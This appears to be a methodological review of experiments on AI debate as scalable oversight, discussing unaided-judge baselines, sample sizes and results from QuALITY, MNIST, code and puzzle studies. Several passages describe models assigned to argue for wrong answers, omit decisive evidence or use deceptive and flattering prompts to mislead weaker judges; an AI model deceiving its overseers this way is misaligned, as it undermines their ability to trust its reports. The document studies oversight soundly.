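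If a study uses voting in the debate condition, it needs to use it in the unaided condition too. Khan and colleagues raised debate accuracy by four points by taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate, and more votes added nothing. For consultancy, voting lowered accuracy by up to half a point. Pooling the verdicts of several human judges, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Comparing those pooled figures with a single person's unaided answers would count the benefit of pooling as a benefit of debate.

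Some evidence suggests that this control is hard to beat. Kenton and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' finding that, on reasoning tasks, discussion between several models did no better than majority voting over the same number of responses. However, those models were trying to improve their own answers, and no weaker judge was involved.

Counting calls matches computation only roughly, because a call to the debater uses more computation than a call to the judge. Matching computation directly would give the unaided judge even more attempts. A study should report which unit it used.

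Elasky and colleagues used a different control, adding a second consultant to the consultancy condition. With the larger of two judges, the score rose by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24), and with the smaller one it fell by 5.6 points (p = 0.003). So the extra computation didn't account for debate's lead with the larger judge. But each consultant wrote and defended its own solution, and the judge marked the two separately, each only once. Having the judge mark the same solution several times and taking a vote would more closely match adding a critic.

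### Judges trained to answer questions

Kenton and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may explain debate's weak results compared with the unaided judge. Developers choose fine-tuning methods partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks ask a model to answer questions directly, as users usually do. A model therefore gets a lot of practice at answering and perhaps very little at deciding which of two arguments is better. If so, J is close to the best the judge can do, while debate accuracy could still rise with training.

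An experiment by Khan and colleagues is consistent with this idea but does not test it. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people, with the correct answer as the target. Its accuracy as a debate judge rose to about the level of Claude 2.1, which had no such training. Training it to imitate the human judges' reasoning made it worse. They did not give another copy the same amount of training in direct answering, so J might have risen just as much.

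A proper test needs three copies of the same judge. The experimenter leaves one unchanged, trains another to answer questions directly, and trains the third to judge debates about the same questions, giving both trained copies the same number of correct answers to learn from. The experimenter then tests all three on new questions, with and without debates. If the hypothesis is right, debate training will raise debate accuracy by more than direct training raises J. Some of the new questions should come from other datasets, in case a judge has only learned the quirks of the training dataset.

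Kenton and colleagues also suggest comparing model judges with human judges. People haven't had this kind of fine-tuning, although most have taken many exams.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it doesn't make J an unfair baseline for existing judges. Someone whose judge does better alone than with a debate has no reason to use debate until the training has been shown to work.

### Solving a problem or marking a solution

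When judges mark someone else's solution, as in the study by Elasky and colleagues, answer-only judging is the condition that removes only the transcript. The experimenters used the same solutions in every condition because otherwise one condition might have had solutions that were easier to mark.

The judge's own solve rate is no substitute. Gemini 3 Flash solves 12.5% of the logic puzzles and judges Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solves 62.5%. Suppose Flash marked each solution by comparing it with its own attempt, and could solve only puzzles that Pro also solves. It would correctly approve 12.5% of the solutions and reject the rest. Only 37.5% of the solutions are wrong, so Flash would be right half the time, no better than chance. To do better, it has to find faults in solutions to puzzles it can't solve.

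A judge with no skill doesn't always score 50% either. In the same study, Qwen3.5-122B solves 73.7% of the programming problems, so a judge that approved all of its solutions would be right about 74% of the time. If a study reports plain accuracy, it should give the no-skill score next to J.

The right baseline depends on the claim. To show that debate produces more accurate marks, for instance as a training signal, a study needs to compare it with answer-only judging. To show that debate gives a judge better answers than it could find alone, a study needs to compare debate with the judge solving the problems itself. That study must also specify what happens when the judge rejects a solution, because a rejection leaves the judge with no answer. To show that the critic's arguments are more useful than extra thinking by the judge, a study needs to compare debate with a vote over repeated answer-only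 verdicts.

### Paired tests and sample size

When both conditions cover the same questions, the analysis should compare them question by question. Suppose a study has 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues sampled from each dataset, and the judge gets 90 right alone and 96 right after debate.

| | Right after debate | Wrong after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right alone | 82 | 8 |
| Wrong alone | 14 | 24 |

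Debate corrected 14 errors and caused 8, a net gain of 6 questions, or 4.7 percentage points. The other 106 questions came out the same way in both conditions, so McNemar's test uses only the 22 that changed. If debate made no difference, each of those would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 8 would occur about 29% of the time (exact p ≈ 0.29).

For the result to be significant at the 5% level, debate would have had to correct 17 of the 22 changed verdicts and make only 5 wrong, a gain of 9.4 points. If the true gain is 4.7 points and verdicts change as often as they did here, a study needs about 610 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting it. With 128 questions, the chance is roughly a quarter at best.

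Pairing greatly reduces the number of questions needed. If the two conditions used different questions, the study would need about 1,400 for each. The reduction depends on how many verdicts change between conditions. If debate had corrected 30 errors and caused 24, the gain would still be 4.7 points, but detecting it would take about 1,500 questions even with pairing. The experimenter can run a small pilot to estimate the share of changed verdicts before fixing the sample size.

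Some verdicts would also change if the judge answered alone twice. Running each condition several times and averaging by question reduces this noise, but the repeats don't count as extra questions. The same applies to the two answer orders, which Kenton and colleagues average for each question before calculating their error bars.

McNemar's test can't handle such averages, because it requires a single right or wrong for each question, so Kenton and colleagues use a paired permutation test. In each of 10,000 runs, they randomly choose for each question whether to swap the two conditions' results, then recalculate the overall difference. The p-value is the share of runs with a difference at least as large as the real one. For macro-F1, which isn't an average over questions, Elasky and colleagues use a paired bootstrap. They draw questions at random with replacement, keep each question's verdicts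 together, and see how much the difference varies.

In the imaginary study, the 95% confidence interval for the gain from debate runs from about −2 to +12 points, so debate could be slightly harmful or very useful. The p-value of 0.29 therefore doesn't show that debate and the unaided judge "performed the same". One of the real null results is similarly inconclusive. On questions with images, Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between debate and the judge alone (p = 0.11), but they made the comparison on only one dataset.

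Elasky and colleagues handle their own null results more carefully. In two pairings of debater and judge, debate changed the score by +1.4 and −0.2 points compared with consultancy. They calculate an 80% chance of detecting gains of about 3.3 and 4.6 points, and conclude only that debate gave no gain larger than roughly 3 to 5 points. The upper ends of the confidence intervals, 3.7 and 3.1 points, are a more direct guide to how large the gains could be, because they reflect the results as well as the design.

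To claim that debate makes no practical difference, researchers should decide beforehand the largest difference that would count as none, then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. If the limit is three points either way and verdicts change as often as in the example, the study would need about 730 questions, even if the two conditions scored exactly the same.

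## Tasks where a text is hidden from the judge

The first debate experiment hid a picture instead of a text. Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and showed each image to two programs but not to the judge. The first program named the correct digit and the second named a wrong one. They then took turns revealing single pixels from the pen stroke until the judge had seen four or six. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the second program could pick misleading ones. The judge was a small neural network already trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It chose whichever of the two named digits fitted the revealed pixels better.

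| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar keeps to one digit | Debate, liar may switch digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

The first debate column can be fairly compared with random pixels, even though the judge without a debate chooses among ten digits and the debate judge chooses between two. Irving and colleagues played each image against all nine possible lies, and the honest program had to beat every one. If the judge saw the same pixels in all nine games, the honest program would win them all exactly when the judge ranked the true digit first out of ten, which is also what the judge must do without a debate. Debate helps because the honest program can choose its pixels to suit the lie. If the liar claims that a 7 is a 1, the honest program can reveal the horizontal bar and ignore everything that would rule out an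 8.

In the last column, the liar wins if the judge chooses any wrong digit. Under this rule, the gain over random pixels falls from 29.5 to 15 points with six pixels, and from 37 to 11.5 points with four.

The programs chose their pixels with a search that tried 10,000 continuations per move and could query the judge. The results therefore approximate the best possible play against this judge, and trained models might not play as well.

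The reference condition was harder to beat than a judge who saw no pixels, who would get about 10% right. Since both judges saw the same number of pixels, the difference in their accuracy measures how much the debaters' choice of pixels helped. None of the story experiments below has an equivalent baseline, such as showing the judge random excerpts as long as the debaters' quotations.

### Judges who could skim the story

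Most later experiments used QuALITY, a dataset of 6,737 four-option questions about 381 texts, most of them science fiction stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) paid writers to read the texts, which are about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, and to write questions that require an understanding of the whole text.

Pang and colleagues gave five readers 45 seconds per question, with the text visible for 40 of those seconds, to identify questions that skimming couldn't answer. If most of these readers got a question wrong, it went into the HARD subset, which contains half the dataset. When three people answered without a time limit, their majority answer was right on 93.5% of all the questions sampled and 89.1% of the HARD ones.

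A judge may score above chance even when the text is hidden. Pang and colleagues trained models on QuALITY's questions and options alone, and the best model got 38.2% of the HARD questions right, against 25% for guessing. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest, it would score about 59% on two-option questions. A judge with no training on QuALITY would presumably find fewer clues in the questions and options.

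*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) was the first debate experiment on these questions, and its judges could see the story for 90 seconds. Fourteen writers argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, chose between two answers given only the story, the story and both sides' quotations, or the story, quotations and arguments. Nobody judged the same question twice.

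Accuracy varied with the way the experimenters had chosen the wrong answer:

| Source of the wrong answer | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often picked it | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers named it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

The quotations raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 2 to 5. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect. If they had left out the condition with quotations but no arguments, they could have reported that debate improved accuracy by 1 to 5 points, and readers could not have known that the quotations were responsible.

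A plausible explanation for the result is that the writers worked independently, so nobody pointed out the flaws in the other side's case. Lack of time probably doesn't explain it, since half the judges who saw arguments answered within 57 seconds, and varying the time limit between 60 and 120 seconds made almost no difference in a pilot.

In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of adding counter-arguments. They recruited 32 new judges, kept the more accurate half after a pilot, and allowed five minutes per judgment. The comparison group saw the story and the quotations but no arguments, and answered 74.8% of questions correctly. Judges who read arguments scored 72.8% after the first arguments and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. Judges could also abstain. Excluding abstentions, accuracy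 was about 81% without arguments and 78% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Poor writing isn't an obvious explanation either, since the researchers rated a sample of the arguments out of ten and the average was above seven for both sides. They noticed that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers. More argument may not help a judge much on such questions.

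These experiments tested whether arguments help someone who can already search the story and read the best quotations from each side. They did not measure judge-alone accuracy with the story hidden, which would probably have been much lower.

### Judges who never saw the story

Michael and colleagues hid the story completely from human judges. The judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies with a human consultant (p = 0.04). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 21 percentage points.

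That calculation treats every session as independent, although some shared a story or even a question. The conditions also weren't fully parallel, because the researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months. They ran extra checks that partly controlled for these problems.

When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. These samples are too small to rule out a ten-point advantage for either method. GPT-4 was also weak in both roles. As a debater, it quoted 127 characters of new text per round, compared with 362 for human debaters. As a consultant, it was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one.

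*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* lists three reasons Michael and colleagues gave for the contrast with the earlier null results. Their debates continued until the judge chose to stop, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't read the story.

The comparison also differed, because Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, whereas the earlier experiments compared it with quotations alone. Both findings could therefore be true of the same debates. People might learn a lot about a story they have never seen by reading a debate, but no more than they would from the quotations it contains.

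Michael and colleagues had no group of unaided judges. The closest substitute is the judges' initial probabilities, which were within 5 points of 50% in 91% of debates and within 15 points in 97%. If those probabilities were well calibrated, the judges could have been right without help at most about 57% of the time (0.91 × 55% + 0.06 × 65% + 0.03 × 100%). But a judge who reported 50% may still have had a useful hunch, and the study didn't make judges choose an answer at that point.

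The researchers estimated a ceiling of 92.5% from the debaters' opinions on whether the official answers were correct. With that ceiling, debate recovered 0.80 of the gap if J was 50%, or 0.76 if J was 57%.

The timed QuALITY readers' scores can't serve as the missing baseline. Those readers had four options instead of two, and some time with the story. Fewer than half of them answered these questions correctly, but that was guaranteed because their answers decided which questions counted as HARD. In the single-turn experiment, people with two options and 90 seconds with the story were right at least 62.5% of the time. Michael and colleagues' judges had two options but no story, so neither group of readers shows what those judges would have scored alone.

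Khan and colleagues measured the unaided accuracy of both model and human judges. Their debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model selected the most persuasive one.

| Condition | Model judge | Gap recovered | Human judges | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 48% | 0 | 60% | 0 |
| Assigned consultancy | 54% | 0.13 | 78% | 0.62 |
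| Debate | 76% | 0.62 | 88% | 0.97 |
| Judge with the story | 92.5% | 1 | 89% (from QuALITY) | 1 |

The human figure of 0.97 probably overstates how close debate came to reading the story, because the 89% ceiling is probably too low. That ceiling comes from other readers, who had four options and answered a sample of the whole HARD subset. Khan and colleagues removed two of the options and kept only questions on which all the unhurried readers had agreed, so they expected people with the story to do better than 89%. Debate recovered 0.80 of the gap if the true ceiling was 95%, and 0.70 if it was 100%.

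Even so, the gains are large. The experiments also cast doubt on two of the explanations for the earlier null results. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters, so interaction wasn't necessary. Extra rounds didn't help the model judges, which did best after one or two. The hidden story is therefore the most likely reason for the difference, although the two sets of experiments also used different debaters and judges.

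### How much the quotations contribute

Khan and colleagues tested the effects of quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters could only quote the story in one version, only argue in another, and do both in a third, as in the main experiment. The judge's accuracy was lowest with arguments alone, higher with both, and much higher still with quotations alone. The order was the same in consultancy.

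So the model judge would have done better if it had seen only the debaters' quotations, without their arguments. The researchers explain that free text makes it easier for a dishonest debater to lie. They kept the arguments in the main experiment because that was more natural for human readers and closer to how people use language models.

The percentage of debate's gain that comes from the quotations depends on whether they are added before or after the arguments. Suppose the judge scores 50% alone, 65% with only the arguments, 85% with only the quotations and 75% with both, for a total gain of 25 points. Quotations added after the arguments contribute 10 points, or 40% of the gain. If they are added first, they contribute 35 points, or 140%, and the arguments then reduce the score by 10 points. The real results have the same problem, because the arguments reduced accuracy once the judge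 had the quotations.

Khan and colleagues ran this test only with a model judge, and human judges may use arguments differently. In the single-turn experiment, however, people were also slightly less accurate with arguments and quotations than with quotations alone.

Other results also suggest that quotations matter a lot. Within a family of models, the more persuasive debaters used more verified quotations. When human judges got a debate wrong, it was usually because the honest debater had made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations. In consultancy, the most common problem was the judge's failure to get the key passages from a dishonest consultant.

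The opposing side is still needed in a quotations-only debate, because each side searches the story for the passages that favour its answer. A dishonest consultant can leave out the decisive passage, as happened in 52% of the mistaken human consultancies that Michael and colleagues examined.

A debater's unquoted claims may also be more believable when the opponent can quote the text. Irving and colleagues described this with a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal a single pixel. If Alice falsely says that a certain pixel is the green of a cat's eye, Bob can win by revealing it. If he doesn't, the judge can believe her without either player using their pixel. Irving and colleagues had played the game only informally, but found it very hard to lie successfully.

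In the human conditions run by Michael and colleagues, consultants quoted more of the story per round than a pair of debaters did (402 characters against 362), yet judges learned less from them. The researchers suggested a similar explanation, that a judge has little reason to trust a consultant's claims and so needs more evidence for each one. If this is right, arguments help by letting the judge decide with fewer quotations. An experiment could test this by fixing the number of quoted words and comparing quotations alone with quotations plus arguments.

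A search engine can also provide quotations. In the original QuALITY experiments, the best model that saw only the question and the options answered 43.3% of the four-option questions correctly. With about 300 words from the text, retrieved by matching sentences to the question, the best model reached 55.4%. When the correct answer was used as the search query, the best accuracy was 78.3%, on a different set of questions. Excerpts chosen using the correct answer evidently reveal a lot about it, even without any argument. A debate study could include a judge who sees 300 retrieved words, to test whether debaters select evidence better than an ordinary search.

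### Is the unaided judge too easy to beat?

The judge scores low in these experiments mostly because the experimenters withheld the text. If that is the judge's only problem, the obvious solution is to provide the text, but almost any method that returns some of it should help. Assigned consultancy raised the accuracy of Khan and colleagues' human judges from 60% to 78%, even though the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Debate also beat the unaided judge on Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, but this isn't much of an achievement if even such a consultant can beat that baseline.

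The hidden text is meant to stand in for knowledge the judge can't easily acquire. In 2018 there were few tasks on which a model could outperform its supervisor, so Irving and colleagues proposed giving the debaters extra information. In their words, this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more".

Michael and colleagues argue that hiding the text from the judge is realistic. A judge could easily read a short story, but no one could read everything a language model absorbed in training. Their debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, yet the judges came within 8.5 points of the estimated ceiling.

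I. e. a low J is a legitimate part of the design.

The gap in accuracy between a judge without the story and a judge who has it shows how much the unaided judge didn't know. But it doesn't make debate's win over the unaided judge more informative, because a consultant or a search engine would also narrow the gap. Comparing debate with a judge who has the story, or with one who sees both sides' quotations without the arguments, is a harder test.

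The comparison between a story and a model's knowledge is also weakest in the conditions where these experiments worked best, because debaters there could prove that a sentence was in the story, while much of what a model knows has no source to quote. Khan and colleagues acknowledge this, and warn that without verified evidence a dishonest debater could invent a rival version of the story that the judge could not check. Their arguments-only version is closer to the case of knowledge without a source, and it had the lowest accuracy of the three versions.

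Fiction also makes the judge's job harder because a story can contain almost anything, while someone judging a debate about medicine or history can reject a claim that conflicts with what they already know. Results from fiction could therefore understate how well judges without quotations would do in a familiar field.

### Later experiments on the same questions

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier, so the accuracies are mainly of historical interest. QuALITY is still in use, and Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) used its HARD questions to study how debate strategies evolve in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*. They started with 35 short prompts in seven styles, such as logic, flattery and deception. Copies of a Qwen 2.5 model debated using these prompts, and another copy judged without seeing the story. After each round, the experimenters generally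 discarded the weaker half of the prompts in each style and had a model write variations on the rest. They repeated this for 20 generations.

One version of the experiment selected prompts for winning debates, and the other selected pairs of prompts for leading the judge to the correct answer. The drop in accuracy from the training questions to new ones was usually smaller for prompts selected for winning, by up to 13.94 percentage points. The researchers also compared the evolved prompts with a fixed set that a model had generated without competition.

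The main results don't include the judge's accuracy without a debate. The central claim doesn't need this baseline, because it is about the difference between two ways of selecting prompts. But the results can't show whether either kind of debate made the judge more accurate than it would have been alone, or by how much.

A baseline from an earlier study wouldn't replace the missing one. Reedi and colleagues used the option after the correct one in the dataset as the wrong answer, while Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong option. An arbitrary wrong answer is often easier to rule out, which would raise J. Some of the test sets also had only three, five or ten questions, so a baseline from a larger set could be far from the right value for them.

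J also depends on the choice of judge. The stories are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues warned that GPT-4 had probably seen them during training. A newer model may also have seen the questions and published discussions of them, so anyone using QuALITY today needs to measure J again.

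## Tasks where the judge sees the whole problem

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge can read the whole problem. They used 128 questions from each of nine datasets, including three where a text was hidden from the judge for comparison. Across all variations, the study required about five million model calls.

| Type of task | Dataset | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | QuALITY | long stories |
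| Hidden text | BoolQ | yes/no questions on Wikipedia articles |
| Hidden text | GPQA-extractive | very hard science, with an expert's explanation as the text |
| Shared information | GPQA | the same science questions without the explanation |
| Shared information | MMLU | school and college subjects |
| Shared information | TruthfulQA | questions that invite common false beliefs |
| Shared information | PrOntoQA | logical deductions from invented facts |
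| Shared information | GSM8KQA | grade-school mathematics, answered with short Python programs |
| Shared information, with images | MMMU | college-level questions about pictures and diagrams |

In the main experiment, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the arguments as either debater or consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task, though the evidence is less clear for the image questions. Kenton and colleagues call consultancy significantly worse on these questions in their main text, but in an appendix they report a significant difference between debate and consultancy on all but the image questions.

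On the hidden-text tasks, debate also beat the judge alone, except with Gemma 7B as the judge, where it made no difference. Debate never matched the full-information judge, which read the text itself, even when the judge was Gemma and both debaters were stronger models.

The text-only tasks with shared information gave a different result for almost every judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with the judge alone |
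|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | no significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | worse |

The researchers think Gemma was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro therefore give the best evidence of how a weaker judge would do, and the researchers conclude from their results that debate helps a little or not at all.

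The p-value for GPT-3.5 is above the significance threshold once that threshold is corrected for testing four judges. The simplest correction (Bonferroni) divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.0125. Even if the study had included only the two most informative judges, the threshold would be 0.025.

The study used 640 questions from five datasets. If verdicts changed between conditions about as often as in the sample-size example above, it had a better than 80% chance of detecting a moderate true gain of five points as statistically significant. It could easily have missed a gain of one or two points.

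The null result on the image questions (p = 0.11) provides little evidence about weaker judges, because only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images and it was again judging copies of itself.

Judges were about as accurate after one round of debate as after three, and it made little difference whether the debaters wrote simultaneously or in turn. Choosing the most persuasive of four drafts didn't help the judge either. When one debater could choose its side, the judge caught more of the strong model's mistakes than in open consultancy, but accepted fewer of its correct answers.

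Kenton and colleagues also compared five debaters of different strengths, rating each by how often Gemini 1.5 Pro chose its answer over an opponent's. All five were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer. This may partly be because developers train these models to be honest, which could make them poor advocates for false answers. On hidden-text tasks, stronger debaters made the judge more accurate. On text-only tasks where the judge saw the same information as the debaters, the debaters differed less in persuasiveness, and the judge's accuracy hardly depended on which one argued. The researchers suggest that a judge relies more on debaters when it can't get the information any other way.

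### What the judge got wrong

Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA.

In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made a logical error, and in the other, the honest debater argued poorly. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's reasoning, but the judge did not use this. Better arguments would probably not have changed many of these verdicts, because the judge already had the information it needed.

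The TruthfulQA mistakes were more varied. Six questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing the interpretation that suited its answer. An unaided judge might have read these questions in their ordinary sense, so debate could make the judge less accurate here. In two other cases the honest debater argued badly, and in two more the dishonest debater got the judge to focus on only part of the question. One mistake was a logical error, and one question required outside information to settle.

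The sample contains only mistakes, so it can't show how often debate corrected an answer the judge would have got wrong alone. It also covers only the strongest judge, and weaker judges may fail for other reasons.

### Two smaller experiments

In a side experiment, Khan and colleagues had already tried debate on a few datasets without a hidden text. According to Kenton and colleagues, debate did no better than asking the judge model directly. But the judge and debaters were the same model, so the experiment tested whether a model can improve its own answers by debating, not whether a weaker judge can supervise a stronger model.

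A later experiment on grade-school mathematics did include weaker judges. It used 100 GSM8K problems, each with the correct answer and a generated wrong one, and had seven debaters and four judges, ranging from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. After a single round of debate, the judges did slightly better than with consultancy, but they didn't consistently beat their unaided scores. More persuasive debaters didn't make the judges more accurate. For any one judge, though, 100 questions are too few to reliably detect a gain of four or five points.

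### A critic that can agree

In all of these experiments, one debater had to defend a wrong answer and the judge chose between two options. In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported much larger gains in experiments that changed both conditions.

The critic in their debates can agree with the proposer's solution, and the judge grades only that solution. Both speakers are copies of the stronger model, and each makes two speeches after the critic chooses a side. The baseline is open consultancy, which has no critic.

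The researchers used 976 programming problems from CodeContests+, where a program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. To solve a puzzle, a model must work out a rule from examples of coloured grids and produce exactly the right new grid.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong solutions. The formula for each is

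F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + errors)

For right solutions, the hits are those the judge accepts, and for wrong solutions, those it rejects. In both cases, the errors are all the right solutions the judge rejects plus all the wrong ones it accepts.

A judge that gives every solution the same verdict scores poorly on macro-F1. If a judge approved every program by Qwen3.5-122B, it would be about 74% accurate, but its F1 would be about 85% for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 would be only 42%. Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because the share of right solutions varies between tasks, and because some protocols, especially consultancy, make a judge more likely to approve solutions.

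Macro-F1 can also make an improvement look larger than accuracy does. When Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B, its accuracy was 7.4 points higher with debate than with consultancy (87.9% versus 80.5%). Its macro-F1 was 14 points higher, because the judge improved mostly on wrong solutions, which were less common than correct ones. These macro-F1 gains are therefore not comparable with accuracy gains from other studies.

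The table gives the results for all five pairings. The accuracies come from the error rates in an appendix, and answer-only judging gives the judge's unaided score.

| Strong model and judge | Task | Debate's lead over open consultancy (macro-F1) | Answer-only accuracy | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 75.8% | 91.7% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 63.0% | 80.7% |
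| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 78.3% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 | 74.9% | 77.6% |

Debate significantly beat consultancy in the top three pairings but not in the other two. When the judge had simpler instructions, debate's lead in the Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B pairing fell to 7.3 points, so its lead across the top three pairings ranges from about 7 to 16 points. The puzzle results are imprecise because there were so few puzzles. The 95% confidence intervals are about 6 to 23 points for the Gemini pairing and 6 to 26 for the Opus pairing.

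In the same three pairings, debate improved on answer-only judging by 10 to 18 points of accuracy. This is stronger evidence for debate than the comparison with consultancy, because an answer-only judge sees no one-sided argument that might mislead it.

The gains are much larger than those Kenton and colleagues found. The difference is hard to explain because the protocols, tasks and judges all changed together, so Elasky and colleagues don't try to explain it in full. Newer models, by about two years, may contribute, as may the fact that no debater has to defend an assigned wrong answer. The tasks may matter too. A judge who chooses between two answers can compare them without help, while a judge who sees only one solution may not think of an alternative until the critic suggests it.

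### Which mistakes debate prevents

Elasky and colleagues emphasise that debate mainly stops judges from accepting wrong solutions. If the verdicts serve as training rewards, accepting a wrong solution is more harmful than rejecting a right one, because it rewards the model for faulty work. But how far debate prevents this mistake depends on the baseline. Each cell in the next table gives the percentage of all solutions that were wrong but accepted, then the percentage that were right but rejected.

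| Judge | Answer-only judging | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
| Opus 4.5 | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 8.7 / 3.4 |

Every judge accepted wrong solutions less often with debate than with consultancy, by 7 to 10 points. On the puzzles, however, consultancy had increased how often judges accepted wrong solutions. The proposer's explanation helped the judge recognise right solutions but also made wrong ones look plausible.

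Opus 4.5 accepted slightly more wrong solutions after a debate than with answer-only judging (22 of 119 puzzles versus 19). It improved overall only because it no longer rejected correct ones. If the aim is to avoid rewarding bad work, debate clearly improved on consultancy with this judge, but not on showing it only the solution.

### When the critic is better than the judge

Models are often better at checking a solution than at producing one. The strong models in this study solved 60% to 74% of the problems and told right from wrong solutions 76% to 91% of the time. This advantage alone doesn't explain why a critic helps, because the models had it in all five pairings, including the two where debate failed.

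Elasky and colleagues found that the critic-judge gap was a better predictor. This gap is the difference between how well the critic and the unaided judge classify the same solutions. They also looked at whether the judge checked the critic's claims or just repeated them. The table uses accuracy to measure the gap, while they used macro-F1.

| Judge | Critic's lead over the judge alone | Gain from debate over the judge alone | Judge did its own checking, answer only | Judge did its own checking, debate |
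|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +15.1 | +15.9 | 78% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | +15.1 | +17.7 | 98% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | +11.1 | +9.6 | 94% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-20B | −3.5 | −0.2 | 67% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.5 | +2.7 | 61% | 53% |

The gain from debate is close to the critic's initial lead in accuracy over the judge. After a debate, every judge's accuracy was within about three points of the critic's, so using the critic's verdict without a judge would have worked about as well. That is safe only if the critic is honest, which the judge is supposed to ensure.

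A second experiment gives stronger evidence, because only the judge changed. The researchers kept the programming debates by Qwen3.5-122B and replaced the judge, Qwen3.5-35B, with Qwen3.5-122B. This raised macro-F1 for answer-only judging by 14 points. With the critic's opening statement added, both judges scored about 85, so the critic's contribution fell from 18.5 points to 4.6 with the better judge.

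### Whether the judge checks

The researchers had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' explanations for correct verdicts and record whether the judge had checked the problem itself, for instance by tracing the code or building a counterexample. With gpt-oss-20B, the rate of such checking fell from 67% to 31% when a debate was available, and to 16% when the judge saw only the critic's opening statement. With Qwen3-4B, it fell from 61% to 25% when the judge saw only the opening statement.

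These rates are rough. For the programming problems, each comes from 51 to 89 transcripts, and no human has checked the reviewing model's labels. A drop from 67% to 16% is too large to be noise, but a consistent error in the labels could have shifted all the rates up or down.

One debate shows how checking a critic's claim can help a judge. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or to report that no such tree exists. The proposer's program used n as the minimum for s, but the correct minimum is 2n − 1, because the root's subtree contains all n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one. Judging alone, Qwen3.5-35B reran the sample inputs, tried one easy case and approved the program. After the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it independently, tested n = 3 with s = 3 (where the minimum is 5) and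 rejected the program.

In another debate, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input n = 0. The critic identified this input but got the program's output wrong. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, replied with a table that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for n = 0, and it approved the solution with 99% confidence.

More checking doesn't always help, either. In a third case, the proposer and the critic correctly agreed that a program worked, but Qwen3.5-35B rejected it for a bug that a line of the code explicitly prevents.

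Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. Their data can't separate these two requirements, because the two judges that checked less also had critics that were little or no better than the judges themselves. Ignoring the critic was reasonable for gpt-oss-20B, because its critic was less accurate than it was.

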